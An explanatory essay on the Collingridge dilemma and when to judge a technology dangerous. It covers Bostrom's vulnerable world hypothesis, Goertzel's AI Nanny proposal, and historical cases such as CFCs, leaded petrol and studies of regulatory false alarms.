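# The Collingridge dilemma and the timing of judging a technology dangerous

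## The dilemma and the enforcer to which it is applied

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology, named after the British researcher David Collingridge, who set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A technology's harms are unknown early in its life, and by the time they are known, changing the technology is slow and expensive. Regulators, legislators and research funders all face the dilemma, but it is most serious for a body whose job is to prevent catastrophe, because that body may not get a second chance. It must decide when to call a technology dangerous, though the harm may appear only after the chance to control the technology has passed.

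### Collingridge's statement

Collingridge worked at the Technology Policy Unit of the University of Aston and was active from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), a critical review of his work, quotes his statement of the dilemma. In a technology's early stages, when control is possible, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences to warrant" controlling it; once those consequences appear, "control has become costly and slow". The word "warrant" leaves room for people to have plenty of early suspicions, even though they don't yet know enough to justify stepping in.

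The dilemma has two halves. The knowledge problem is that people know too little early on to justify controlling a technology. The control problem is that by the time they know of the harm, control has become expensive, slow or impossible. This happens because of entrenchment, the growth of investments, habits, interests and dependent technologies around the original one. The control window is the period in which people can still stop or redirect a technology at acceptable cost.

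Liebert and Schmidt, in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), identify three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and the power of particular actors to intervene. They also remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. A historian can tolerate this vagueness when studying a finished case, but an official who has to decide this year whether to forbid a line of work needs to know how much time is left to control it, and the dilemma offers no way to work that out.

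Collingridge had in mind large, familiar and mostly industrial cases. Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, names nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the automobile. Genus and Stirling add system-built high-rise blocks, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. They also describe what Collingridge called the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. In that case there was an early judgment, but it understated the danger.

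Societies survived all of these mistakes, and Parson argues that experience refutes the starkest reading of the dilemma, that adequate control is impossible. Industrial countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, but regulation broadly caught up. Parson counts this pattern as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change occurs during the lag, and a catastrophe would violate that condition. Collingridge's own remedy, which was to prefer technologies whose errors people can find quickly and undo cheaply, likewise assumes that people survive to correct the errors.

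### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), describes a kind of harm that society could not correct afterwards. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than to particularly careful technology policy. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

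Bostrom's main illustration, "easy nukes", starts from real events. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. It later turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough.

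In that world, Szilard cannot persuade many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. Suppose he convinces the US government anyway, and it closes the university physics departments. The students and lecturers shut out of their field wonder why, and some of them work it out. Scientists in other countries make the discovery independently. Confiscating glass does little good because pieces of it lie everywhere. After several cities have been blown up, the authorities resort to paid informants, police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down altogether.

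Bostrom draws a general hypothesis from the story. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order. States have limited means of stopping individuals and small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems where vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that there are always a few people (the "apocalyptic residual") who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

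In the paper, "devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. The first figure is more than double the share of the population killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

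He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type-1, "easy nukes":** mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about.
- **Type-2a, "safe first strike":** powerful actors, usually states, have the means to devastate civilization and face incentives to use them.
- **Type-2b, "worse global warming":** a great many people each have reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is ruinous.
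- **Type-0, "surprising strangelets":** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who intend no harm set it off, as in a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting the Earth into strange matter.

Bostrom has little hope of changing human motives or halting invention, though he grants that giving up some especially dangerous lines of research can make sense. He considers two remedies general enough: preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing means the capacity to intercept, with extremely high reliability, any individual or small group preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and human officers investigate anything that seems suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global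 governance means the capacity to make states comply when they have incentives not to, for instance by ordering them to dismantle their nuclear weapons and sending inspectors.

He acknowledges that such powers could shield a despotic regime from rebellion, and that a world government that adopted a bad ideology might never allow the experiments that would show a better way. He does not judge in the paper whether the protection is worth these risks.

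### A guardian with a limited job

Bostrom's argument supports governance strong enough to prevent great-power war, suppress arms races and regulate potential black balls, but it need not make states cooperate on anything else. A narrow enforcer is an authority with global power to stop catastrophes and no mandate beyond that. It might be an international institution, a single dominant superpower (which Bostrom notes could fill the role in theory) or a machine.

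The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made the best-known proposal of the last kind. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, explores building an AI with "mildly superhuman intelligence and surveillance powers". The AI would be meant to delay the Singularity, the arrival of dramatically superhuman AI and the upheaval expected to follow, either for ever or until people understand how to bring it about well. Meanwhile, it would protect them from the destructive potential of AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

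Goertzel's earlier essay, *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), gives the design in more detail. It describes a system perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. The system would be programmed with strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly altering its own intelligence, or doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

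Goertzel's case for building an AI Nanny rests on five premises: nobody can realistically halt the advance of technology; this advance lets smaller groups do greater damage with less skill and money; humans are becoming less able to monitor it; a guardian would be significantly easier to build than a machine with a predictably high chance of producing a good Singularity; and a permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable. He treats the first four as likely but uncertain, and the fifth as a value judgment. He reluctantly concluded that the AI Nanny should be built, comparing it to government, which he considers offensive but necessary because of human nature.

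The fourth premise has drawn the sharpest challenge. According to LessWrong's reference entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making such a guardian safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly superintelligence.

Goertzel's AI is also less narrow than its protective role suggests. Its mandate includes helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing, which covers a good deal of what governments ordinarily do. Without those duties, it would be close to a narrow enforcer, but it would still need some form of the order to prevent the *development* of technologies that threaten its other goals. Under that order, it would act before anyone had used the technology, and perhaps before anyone had built it.

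### Assessing, classifying and enforcing

The phrase "stopping dangerous technology" covers three distinct acts that can happen at different times and go wrong in different ways. Assessing a technology means studying its likely effects. Classifying it means officially judging it dangerous enough to restrict. Enforcing a restriction means making people obey it.

Assessment can take place without either of the others. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer had the possibility investigated, the calculations indicated that it would not happen, and the bomb project went on. Even an alarming assessment may not lead to restraint. Szilard and Albert Einstein convinced the US government that nuclear fission could produce a terrible weapon, and the government built it as fast as it could. More generally, Bostrom points out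 that risk assessment lowers risk only if it leads to some other countermeasure.

Classification can also come before enforcement, and it can apply to a research direction as well as a device. A research direction is a line of inquiry defined by what it aims to make possible, and an authority may restrict one before any product exists. One example is laser isotope separation for enriching uranium, which Bostrom would discourage because it could make bomb material cheaper to produce. More broadly, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement that would restrict "dangerous AI research" as well as the scale of AI training. Someone would have to decide which research counts as dangerous, since even thorough inspections could not settle that question.

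A narrow enforcer might seem able to avoid such decisions, because it would leave scientists alone and step in only when somebody began to prepare an attack. Bostrom's remedies tend toward this approach, since he thinks policing and governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and so make it safe to continue doing science.

But the enforcer has to recognise the preparations. Bostrom says that whether it can depends on how long they take, how visible they are, and whether they differ from behaviour that nobody wants to prohibit. In the "easy nukes" world, a person connecting a battery to a piece of metal between two sheets of glass looks like a hobbyist to anyone who does not know what the arrangement does, so the enforcer must already have classified the technique as dangerous. Bostrom writes that, in an unfavourable case, intense control could be needed within hours or days of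 a vulnerability coming into view. An enforcer that wants more time has to look at the earlier research that will lead to the discovery. In the "easy nukes" world, that research is nuclear physics, which leads to reactors as well as bombs, and at that stage nobody has yet learned how hard bombs are to make.

Waiting is an even worse policy for hidden risks. In Bostrom's definition of a Type-0 vulnerability, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead because they wrongly expected the benefits to exceed the costs. There would be no attacker to intercept, and an enforcer with complete power over every laboratory would still let the fatal experiment proceed if it understood the risks no better than the scientists did. So even an enforcer allowed to act only to prevent catastrophe would have to judge research that appears unrelated to catastrophe.

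In Bostrom's original urn, that judgment would be hopeless because the colour of each ball is a complete surprise. He therefore gives the balls textures that correlate with their colours, so that someone reaching into the urn has some clue before drawing one. He cites Collingridge in the same discussion, conceding that it is difficult to slow the dangerous technologies while speeding up the protective ones. A narrow enforcer can wait for the clues if they are good and still act while the technology can be controlled, but if they are poor, it may have to forbid research that nobody yet has any evidence against.

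## What can be known about a technology's dangers before it exists

People start out ignorant of at least three things about a new technology: how it could physically cause harm, how its owners will use it, and how everybody else will react to that use. They learn these things at different times, whereas Collingridge's knowledge problem makes ignorance sound like a single quantity that shrinks as a technology matures.

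Scientists can sometimes work out how a device might cause harm before anyone builds it, as they did when they calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. But if nobody has discovered the mechanism of harm, decades of ordinary use may not reveal it.

A technology's uses are harder to foresee from a laboratory. When Edward Parson wrote *Social Control of Technological Risks*, gene-editing kits were going on sale for about $200, and their effects would depend on what thousands of hobbyists decided to make at home.

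Reactions usually come last, because the technology has to spread first. For example, cars with better fuel economy cost less to drive, so people drive further and lose up to a third of the fuel saving. But some reactions come before anyone has used the technology. Parson mentions the worry that governments will make smaller cuts in greenhouse gas emissions if they believe that cheap ways of cooling the planet will be available.

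### Where foresight has worked and where it has failed

Parson reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and identifies three types of risk that societies have managed fairly well and three that they have struggled to manage. The types overlap, and he does not present them as a complete taxonomy.

Most of the successes involved new technologies that did harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still burns fuel, emits known pollutants and leaves known wastes. Parson writes that "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Regulators can therefore predict much of the damage without understanding the invention in detail. This is encouraging for a narrow enforcer, because some potential catastrophes would also do harm in familiar ways. For instance, regulators can know what enriched uranium can do before anyone has a working laser isotope separation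 plant.

Nuclear power stations and airliners are harder to analyse, because a disaster would come from a rare combination of failures in a complicated system. Parson thinks societies have managed them well because control is unusually strong. Engineers build in several layers of protection, a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people at the time and may eventually kill about 4,000 more through cancer. Parson compares this with an estimated 13,200 deaths from the pollution of US coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. He concedes that a few decades with low casualties cannot prove that a rare disaster is unlikely, and his favourable judgement does not cover nuclear waste or the diversion of material to weapons.

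Some experiments could cause a catastrophe by themselves. Parson's examples are early genetic engineering, work on making lethal flu viruses transmissible, and particle colliders. The least is known in these cases, because the researchers are disturbing a natural process that nobody has disturbed before, and experts disagree about whether there is any danger at all. Control is comparatively easy, since funding bodies can withhold money and the researchers form a small, close-knit community. Parson hesitates to call the outcomes successes, because if the experts knew too little, their risk assessments may have been more of a ritual than a basis for deciding, and humanity may just have been lucky.

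Nearly all of the most contentious environmental disputes of the past half-century began when scientists discovered a new mechanism of harm in something previously thought benign. In the 1950s Arie Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles smog to car exhaust. In the early 1960s Rachel Carson publicised how certain organic chemicals build up in animals' bodies. Thirty years later, Theo Colborn and her colleagues showed that some of the same chemicals interfere with hormones at much lower concentrations, so people had known about one danger of these chemicals without knowing about the other. Parson concludes that a new mechanism is a better predictor of difficulty and delay than a new technology. Scientists sincerely disagree about the mechanism at first, and businesses with money at stake add objections.

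Other harms depend mainly on how people respond to the technology. If parents could select genes for intelligence, each family might feel obliged to do so because others were, and nobody could have predicted that competition from biology alone. Restricting such a technology prevents its good uses as well as its bad ones, while policing how people use it requires monitoring a great many of them.

Finally, some technologies are so loosely defined that officials struggle to say what a restriction covers. Parson's examples include synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and climate engineering, each a single name for many methods with different risks. A rule based on the name is likely to restrict harmless work and miss dangerous work. Researchers can also evade it, as they did when legislators tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research. An enforcer that classifies a research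 direction very early is especially likely to define its boundaries badly, because researchers have not yet worked out what they are doing.

### Chlorofluorocarbons

The history of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) shows how long a mechanism of harm can go unnoticed. In the 1920s refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which were toxic or flammable and could kill people exposed to them. Around 1930, as Jacobsen recounts in *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion*, chemists at the refrigerator company Frigidaire, led by Thomas Midgley, developed CFCs as a replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning solvents as well, and by the early 1970s they were making nearly a million tons a year.

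The British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air and found that practically all of one type ever made was still there. In 1973 he wrote in the journal *Nature* that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". He thought the compounds were safe because they did not react with anything. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved* reports that he later found his statement to be completely wrong. Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about the measurements at a conference in 1972 and wondered where such stable molecules would end up.

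He and his colleague Mario Molina published the answer in June 1974. Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, estimated that the molecules might stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years. Over that time they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine atoms. Each atom then takes part in two reactions:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

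ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second releases the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise make life on land impossible.

Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs in spray cans, but growth in other uses offset the reduction. The chemical industry replied that the data were inconclusive and that refrigerators and air conditioners had no obvious alternative. Even researchers who accepted the theory expected no noticeable depletion until the middle of the twenty-first century. In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica in September had fallen by 40 per cent. Governments agreed to halve CFC production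 in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, thirteen years after the warning and more than half a century after the invention of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase it out completely.

Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated what would have happened if the world had acted at once on the 1974 warning about CFCs. They assumed that from 1975 countries made the substitutions that existing technology allowed, such as replacing nearly all the CFCs in spray cans, and then followed the Montreal Protocol as they actually did. Peak levels of ozone-destroying chemicals over the poles would have been about 30 per cent lower, and the ozone hole would have closed about 25 years sooner. The hole would still have opened, because CFCs used well before 1974 were enough to cause it.

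In the case of the ozone hole, the window for control closed before anyone knew of the danger. But the damage was reversible, and the technology was less entrenched than the industry had suggested. According to Willi and colleagues, the eventual change to safer substances cost so little that few consumers noticed. If the same delay had preceded a harm from which people could not recover, even a perfect response to the first warning would have come too late.

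With CFCs, people also learned the uses before the chemistry, which is the reverse of the usual order. By the 1960s the uses were well known, but nobody had asked what happened to the gas after it leaked out of a refrigerator. Scientists could in principle have worked out that chemistry in advance.

### Warnings that came long before action

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of historical case studies from the European Environment Agency, distinguishes three states of knowledge. Under risk, people know the possible impacts and their probabilities; under uncertainty, they know only the possible impacts; and under ignorance, they know neither. The report classes CFCs before 1974 as a case of ignorance, but suggests that certain properties of a chemical, such as persistence in the environment, could predict harm that nobody has yet identified.

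That rule would have flagged CFCs, whose persistence was part of their appeal. Applied strictly in 1930, it would also have kept people using refrigerators that contained poisonous gas, and it would have flagged every other long-lasting compound, harmless or not. An enforcer can use such a rule to decide where to look, but not to determine how many of the things it flags are dangerous.

The collection is better known for cases in which people did have specific information. The European Environment Agency dates the first reports of injury from radiation to 1896, the first clear and credible warning about asbestos to 1898, and the comparable warning about CFCs to 1974. The collection also examines eleven other hazards, and its editors conclude that in many cases people clearly ignored early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones.

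Regulators had often been warned in these cases, which counts against a simple reading of Collingridge, on which they fail to act early because nobody can warn them. Collingridge's word "warrant" still fits, because the evidence needed to warrant control depends on the standard of proof, and a society that lowers its standard can act earlier on the same evidence. The 2001 volume describes a range of standards, from "reasonable grounds for concern" to the criminal law's "beyond reasonable doubt". It treats the choice between them as a political decision that should depend on the size of the possible harm, the claimed benefits, the alternatives and the consequences of being wrong in either direction.

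It cannot eliminate the problem, however. The warnings in these histories were early compared with the response, but some came late in the life of the technology. CFCs had been on the market for four decades before the warning about them. A warning about one harm may also leave another undiscovered. According to the editors, the link between asbestos and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually affects the lining of the lungs, was unknown until 1959, sixty years after the first warning about asbestos.

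The editors also chose, with hindsight, hazards that turned out to be real, so every warning in their book looks wise. An official at the time would have received those warnings mixed with others that came to nothing, and would have needed to know how common such false alarms were.

### Counting false alarms

The 2001 volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautionary action that proved unnecessary, but found no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume in 2013. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation.

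The study counted a case as a regulatory false positive if the authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", defined as 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. To judge the evidence, it used reviews by international bodies where these existed, then national reviews, then scientific journals. It classified the 88 cases as follows.

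| Judgment | Number of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone depletion, asbestos in schools |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones, acrylamide in food |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk would create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
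| False positive | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

Only two of the four false positives were restrictions on a technology. The US government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism does not apply to humans. US regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 after animal studies showed harmful effects, and they were slow to approve other uses of irradiation even as evidence of safety accumulated. The corn blight case was a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 because of a mistaken expectation that the blight would do as much damage as it had in 1970.

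The swine flu case did the most harm to people. In early 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain resembling the 1918 flu, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when health officials suspended the programme, because a rare neurological disease was more common among vaccinated people. The epidemic never came. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea.

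Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives, and that the fear of them is misplaced. They have a good case against the critics of regulation, because most of the 88 examples came from a handful of books and articles, several of them written to show that regulators overreact. Those writers would presumably have used clear false alarms if they had known of many, yet more of their examples turned out to be real dangers than false alarms.

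But these figures do not give the probability that an early judgment will be wrong. The cases were drawn from complaints, so they leave out needless restrictions that nobody wrote about, and there is no count of all the precautionary measures governments have taken. More than a third of the cases remain unsettled, and some of those may turn out to be false positives. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that sorting the cases also involves judgment. For example, Parson considers nuclear power a well-managed risk with surprisingly few victims, but Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that the US overreacted to it, partly because of the cost of nuclear electricity and the unsolved problem of waste.

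Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false positive excludes false alarms that regulators did not act on, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. If an authority had banned the vaccine on the strength of the first small study, it would have produced another false positive and probably outbreaks of measles. The low total of false positives therefore reflects the habits of agencies that, according to Hansen and Tickner, concentrate on avoiding unnecessary regulation. It is little guide to how many false positives an authority would produce if it acted before the evidence was in.

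The definition also requires good evidence that the activity was safe. Saccharin and irradiated food stayed available for study, and scientists eventually tested them about as thoroughly as any suspected hazard. If an enforcer stops a research direction completely, researchers may never do the work that would have shown it to be harmless, and the mistake will then not appear in a count like this one.

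Allan Mazur of Syracuse University found a less favourable figure when he examined 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about technology and health. Another researcher had compiled the list in the 1970s, before it was clear whether many of the claims were true, so it lacks the hindsight of the agency's histories. According to a Resources for the Future review of Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not. Mazur counted alarms whether or not a government acted on them, so his ratio is more relevant to an authority that means to respond to alarms early.

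He also found that the valid warnings usually differed from the others from the start. They were more likely to come from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agency or a campaign group, and more likely to appear when there were no other health scares in the news. The amount of publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was valid. Such clues are a modest real-world version of the textures on the balls in Bostrom's urn. They improve the odds of judging a warning correctly, but they would have misled an official about Rachel Carson, who wrote as a journalist and a citizen when the public was already worried about other health scares.

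### Mapping technologies in advance

All of these warnings concerned substances and devices that already existed. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes looking for dangers before anyone invents them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as drawing balls at random from an urn, then relies on surveillance and policing to deal with the results. Ćirković argues that it would make more sense to identify the black balls, the dangerous technologies, while they are still in the urn and leave them there.

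Researchers could look for dangers in advance by mapping possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in strategy games, which shows what a player must invent before something else becomes available. They would first establish which technologies depend on which others, then mark the branches that threaten civilization, and only then consider whether to block any of them. They could begin with exploratory engineering, the study of devices that known physics allows but nobody can yet build. Ćirković also points to forecasting methods, already applied to the aerospace industry, that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation.

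Bostrom wrote that giving up technologies looks "exceedingly unpromising" as a general policy. Ćirković responds by comparing the task to repairing a broken-down car. The repair looks just as unpromising to an owner who knows nothing about the car's tens of thousands of parts. A mechanic can do it without knowing every part, because he has a rough mental map of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. Ćirković believes that technology can always be mapped in this way, since engineers develop each new device by explicable steps from what they already have.

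Ćirković considers the objection that the space of possible technologies is far too complex to map. On this view, a technology that nobody has yet predicted is probably only remotely connected to existing knowledge. The worst dangers might also work through society and culture in ways that would be extremely difficult to model, for instance if advances in neurotechnology distorted public debate across the world. Ćirković replies that experts have often called things impossible that later became routine. Auguste Comte said nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars, Orville Wright said no aeroplane would fly from New York to Paris, and John von Neumann thought in 1949 that computers had reached their limits. Ćirković grants that this does not show the mapping problem can be solved, but he places the burden of proof on the sceptic.

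The examples do little to support his argument. They show that people should be slow to call a project impossible, but they also show that Wright and von Neumann wrongly predicted the future of technologies they had helped to create. Moreover, a mechanic learns from thousands of cars that have already broken down, while nobody has a stock of ruined civilizations to learn from.

The map would be most useful where the mechanism is known and the question is how hard a device would be to build. It might show, for example, that several unrelated lines of research would each make enriched uranium cheaper. It would be much less useful against a mechanism nobody has discovered. A careful map drawn in 1930 would have placed CFCs under refrigeration, with no line to the ozone layer. A good map would also be dangerous, because it would show anyone who wanted to destroy civilization which branch to work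 on.

### Treating the possible as the expected

In *If and Then* (2007), an essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a way of reasoning about harms from technologies that might never exist. Writers who reason this way say that if a certain technology became possible, it would have certain consequences, and conclude that society must deal with them now. They start with the technology as only a possibility but end up treating it as something on its way. Nordmann regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought that such arguments wasted it on imagined futures, at the expense of developments already under way.

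To illustrate the mistake Nordmann describes, suppose that a line of research leads to catastrophe only if four things happen in turn, each with an even chance once the previous one has happened. The probability of catastrophe is then one in sixteen. An enforcer that ignored these conditions and treated the catastrophe as certain would overstate the danger by a factor of sixteen. One in sixteen is still an alarming chance of losing civilization, though, so Nordmann's criticism does not justify ignoring speculative harms. It implies that the enforcer should keep the conditions in the calculation and weigh the possible harm against the certain loss from forbidding the research.

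In most real cases nobody can supply the four probabilities. Parson expects more risks to come from poorly understood mechanisms and from social reactions, and he wants risk assessment to include speculation even without those probabilities. Assessors would ask how people might want to use a new capability, describe how it could lead to harm, and try to set bounds on what is possible, without presenting their conclusions as established facts. They would also have to state their uncertainty openly, in numbers if they could. He hopes this would make some speculation respectable, keep it disciplined, and prevent worst cases from dominating the discussion.

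## How control is lost as a technology develops

A technology becomes entrenched while assessors are still learning how it does harm. A few engineers can abandon a prototype in an afternoon, but once millions of people own the product, stopping it means replacing the equipment that relies on it and overcoming resistance from the companies that sell it. Collingridge called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost", which usually rises with time.

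### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment begins when engineers design other things to work with the new technology. By the early 1970s, for example, many American cars had high-compression engines that needed either lead in their petrol or a higher grade of fuel. People who own these dependent technologies then have a reason to defend the original one, even if they don't otherwise care about it.

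Genus and Stirling describe several further obstacles that Collingridge identified, including competition. When rival firms or countries all assume that a certain technology will dominate, they compete to improve it and no longer explore alternatives. A firm that pauses to check whether the technology is safe risks falling behind.

Technologies that are large and slow to build are harder to control. Nuclear power stations and big irrigation schemes come in large units, take years to build, and need special infrastructure and a lot of capital before they produce anything. Their scale can make each unit of output cheaper, but planners may discover a mistake only after spending the money, and they cannot limit the damage by closing one small plant among many.

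Long construction times also force planners to forecast demand years ahead, which can lead to what Collingridge called the hedging circle. Suppose a government planning its electricity supply fears a shortage more than a surplus. It forecasts demand generously and orders large power stations to match. When the stations open, electricity is plentiful and consumers grow used to having more of it. Demand rises towards the forecast, and the planners conclude that they were right and use the same method next time. Energy efficiency and small local generators look riskier because they might leave the country short, although part of the demand exists only because the government built the stations.

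The experts who could point out the mistake may not be looking for it. Collingridge thought technical experts tended to be too optimistic and to serve the narrow needs of the large organisations and governments that commissioned their work. An established industry can usually pay for more expertise than its critics, and official secrecy may keep important facts from outsiders. Sometimes one or a few people dominate a field, as Robert Kehoe did in research on lead.

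### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors was competing with Ford and wanted a more powerful Cadillac, but the new engine suffered from "knock", which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* recounts how the company's chemist Thomas Midgley, who later led the development of CFCs, found that tetraethyl lead prevented knock. He already knew that alcohol could be used instead. In October 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30 per cent alcohol and told the engineers that it burned cleanly and did not knock. According to Kovarik's *ETHYL*, adding three grams of the lead compound to a gallon of petrol has about the same effect on knock as adding a pint and a half of alcohol. But alcohol was likely to be much less profitable than tetraethyl lead.

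People had known since Roman times that lead was poisonous. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. Thomas Midgley of General Motors replied that the company had considered the question very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive died within days of one another, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms.

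At a conference the Surgeon General called in May 1925, speakers for the industry argued that nobody had shown leaded petrol to be a danger to the public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, anticipated Collingridge's dilemma by 55 years when he predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

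The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that the danger might be greater once leaded petrol was in wide use and asked for long-term research, but the Public Health Service never carried it out. Needleman and Gee write that General Motors and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, conducted and funded all studies of it for the next forty years.

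Kehoe was the leading figure in that research. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of childhood lead poisoning, records that he was Ethyl's medical director from 1925 to 1958 and also ran a laboratory funded by the lead and car industries. In his early studies he compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant who did not. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it occurred naturally in the body and could not be very harmful at ordinary levels. Critics objected that everyone in the plant might have breathed the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City, found lead in them too, and took this as confirmation.

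Kehoe's findings became the basis for an official threshold below which exposure counted as safe. While people stayed below it, regulators had no recognised harm to act on. Kehoe also insisted on strictly separating conjecture from hard facts about harm. Nriagu (1998) argues in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that this rule led to the lead industry regulating itself. The companies that demanded the data were also the only ones paying anyone to collect it. Here the control problem made the knowledge problem worse, because an entrenched industry kept the public ignorant for longer.

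The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged the threshold in 1965. Using evidence such as ancient ice and mummies, he and his colleagues showed that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's supposedly unexposed groups had also been contaminated. In the 1960s US health officials considered a child's blood lead elevated at 60 micrograms per decilitre, and by the early 1990s they had lowered the figure to 10. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* gives the current figure as 3.5 and reports that no level can be called safe. In a survey from the late 1970s, 99.8 per cent of young American children had levels above 5.

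By the time Patterson published his work, leaded petrol was widely used. At least 70 per cent of American petrol contained Ethyl's additive by the mid-1930s, and in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising its safety. A British committee approved the additive in 1930, after taking advice from Kehoe.

Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, describe the resistance they met at the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) when they drafted the first US health-based limits on lead in gasoline. They note that before 1970 no federal agency had clear authority to protect the public from such hazards. During the 1973 oil embargo, senior executives told them that removing lead was politically impossible. An industry advertisement claimed that it would waste a million barrels of oil a day,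 while the EPA estimated 30,000. Critics also warned that as many as 50 refineries might not survive, but only one closed, a small and old one.

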